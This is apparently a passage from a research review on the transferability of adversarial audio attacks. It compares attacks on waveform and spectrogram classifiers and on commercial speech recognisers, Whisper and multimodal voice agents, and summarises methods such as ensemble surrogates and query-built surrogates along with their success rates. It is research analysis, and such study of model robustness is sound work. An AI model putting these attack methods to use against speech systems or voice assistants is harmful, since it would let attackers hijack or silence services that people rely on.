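The attack was loud, with an SNR of about 11 dB, so the perturbation had roughly 8% of the speech's energy. It scored 1.18 on PESQ, near the bottom of the scale. Chen and colleagues call it imperceptible, but part of their definition is that listeners don't mistake the voice for the chosen speaker's, and a plainly noisy recording can meet that criterion. The standard attack was almost as loud, so volume doesn't explain the improvement. The high success rates could still depend on volume, and a quieter perturbation, at an SNR of 30 dB, might transfer much less often.

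### Waveform models and spectrogram models

Even an untargeted attack on a single label may not transfer if the surrogate and target take sound as input in different forms. *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain* (Tian, Long and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers of city sounds such as sirens and drilling. Some classifiers took the waveform as input, and others took a mel spectrogram. The test used 1,000 one-second clips that every model classified correctly, and the attacks could change each sample of a clip by at most 0.01.

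| Attack made on | Success on a waveform model | Success on a spectrogram model |
|---|---|---|
| The waveform model | 96.0% | 19.0% |
| The spectrogram model | 23.7% | 88.6% |

The high figures appear to be for the surrogates themselves, not for transfer within each kind. The other two figures measure transfer and are low for such an easy task.

Tian and colleagues suggest that both the conversion to a spectrogram and the difference in network structure could be responsible. For example, a waveform model may respond to phase, which the spectrogram discards. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

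Their solution is to attack one model of each kind together. The combined output is

η × f_w(x) + (1 − η) × f_s(F(x))

where f_w is the waveform model, f_s is the spectrogram model, F is the conversion to a spectrogram, and η is the weight given to the waveform model. Gradients can pass back through F to the individual samples, so both models help to shape a single waveform perturbation. With equal weights, the waveform model tended to dominate, so the method adjusts η at each step to favour the model that the attack is neglecting.

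The success rates in the paper's opening chart rise to 96.6% and 89.8% with this method, but they match the results for the two surrogates, both ResNet-18 networks. Success on other models was much lower:

| Model not used to make the attack | Waveform version | Spectrogram version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 69% |
| DenseNet-121 | 40% | 47% |
| Two networks of other designs | 35% and 37% | 29% and 45% |
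| Network trained to resist attacks | 7% | 6% |

The averages were 36.5% for waveform models and 39.3% for spectrogram models. With equal weights, they were 36.0% and 35.4%, so adjusting η added little on models the attacker had not used.

Transfer depends on the network's design as well as its input. In another test, Tian and colleagues started with three surrogates (two waveform models and one spectrogram model) and added a spectrogram ResNet-18. The attack's success rate on the spectrogram version of ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family, rose from 39% to 70%. On ShuffleNet, which also takes spectrograms as input but has a different design, it stayed at 48%.

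Image attackers rarely face mismatched input formats, because nearly all image classifiers read pixels. The six networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked were also trained on the same photographs, each gave a single label, and any change of label counted as success. Their universal perturbations therefore transferred under about the most favourable conditions available. The DeepSpeech copies also shared an input format and training data, but the attack had to produce an exact phrase. Comparing the two results therefore gives little evidence about whether images are inherently easier to attack than sound.

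### Commercial services and the gap today

Results on commercial recognisers are still uneven. *Whispering Under the Eaves* tested universal perturbations on four services, all with error rates below 5% on clean speech. Three earlier methods worked well on some services and poorly on others, while the paper's own method was effective on all four. An attack's success on one commercial recogniser is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another. The attacks aimed only to prevent correct transcription, which is easier than producing a chosen sentence.

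Jin and colleagues describe two earlier methods that make targeted attacks on unknown recognisers easier. Devil's Whisper queries the recogniser and uses the answers to build a local surrogate. It worked on assistants from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but needed many queries. TransAudio instead deletes, inserts or replaces individual words. Such changes are easier targets than a whole new sentence, which fits the finding that simpler targets transfer more often.

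Untargeted transfer is still an active problem for images too. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) made attacks using a single network, Inception-v3, and tried them on Baidu's commercial classifier, which recognises over 100,000 categories. It counted how often the correct answer lost first place and how often it dropped out of the top five. The paper's method beat competing methods by at least five percentage points on both measures. But the test used only 60 images, so a five-point lead amounts to three images.

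For assistants that take both sound and text, the clearest successful transfer so far was to voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft. This transfer was probably also between closely related models, so it doesn't show that an attack developed on one company's assistant would work on an unrelated one.

Attacks don't always transfer between models in the same family. The sounds that muted one size of Whisper failed on the others. Perturbations did transfer from Whisper to its fine-tuned versions, but those versions started from Whisper's weights, and the attack counted any transcription error as a success.

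The gap in transfer between images and speech has probably narrowed, most clearly for targeted attacks on speech recognisers with similar self-supervised pretraining. Untargeted attacks now transfer well in both domains, so there may be little general difference left. The remaining gap for targeted attacks is harder to judge, because the low transfer rates for images in the previous section come from papers from 2016 to 2021 and don't show how well such attacks transfer between current image models.

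Shared foundation models (large pretrained networks that other developers adapt) are probably one reason for the change. The wav2vec 2.0 comparison supports this directly, and the tests with increasingly similar surrogates also support it. But better attack methods also matter. Against the same Azure speaker recognition system, Chen and colleagues raised the success rate from 18.9% to 89.6% by changing the attack.

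A targeted version of the *TransferBreaker* experiment would help to separate the effect of shared weights from that of the attack method. Researchers could run the same attack on a private model's base and on an unrelated recogniser of equal accuracy, with the same target sentences and SNR, then test the resulting audio on the private model. If the target sentences transferred only from the base, shared weights would be the likely reason. If they transferred about equally from both, the attack method would probably matter more.
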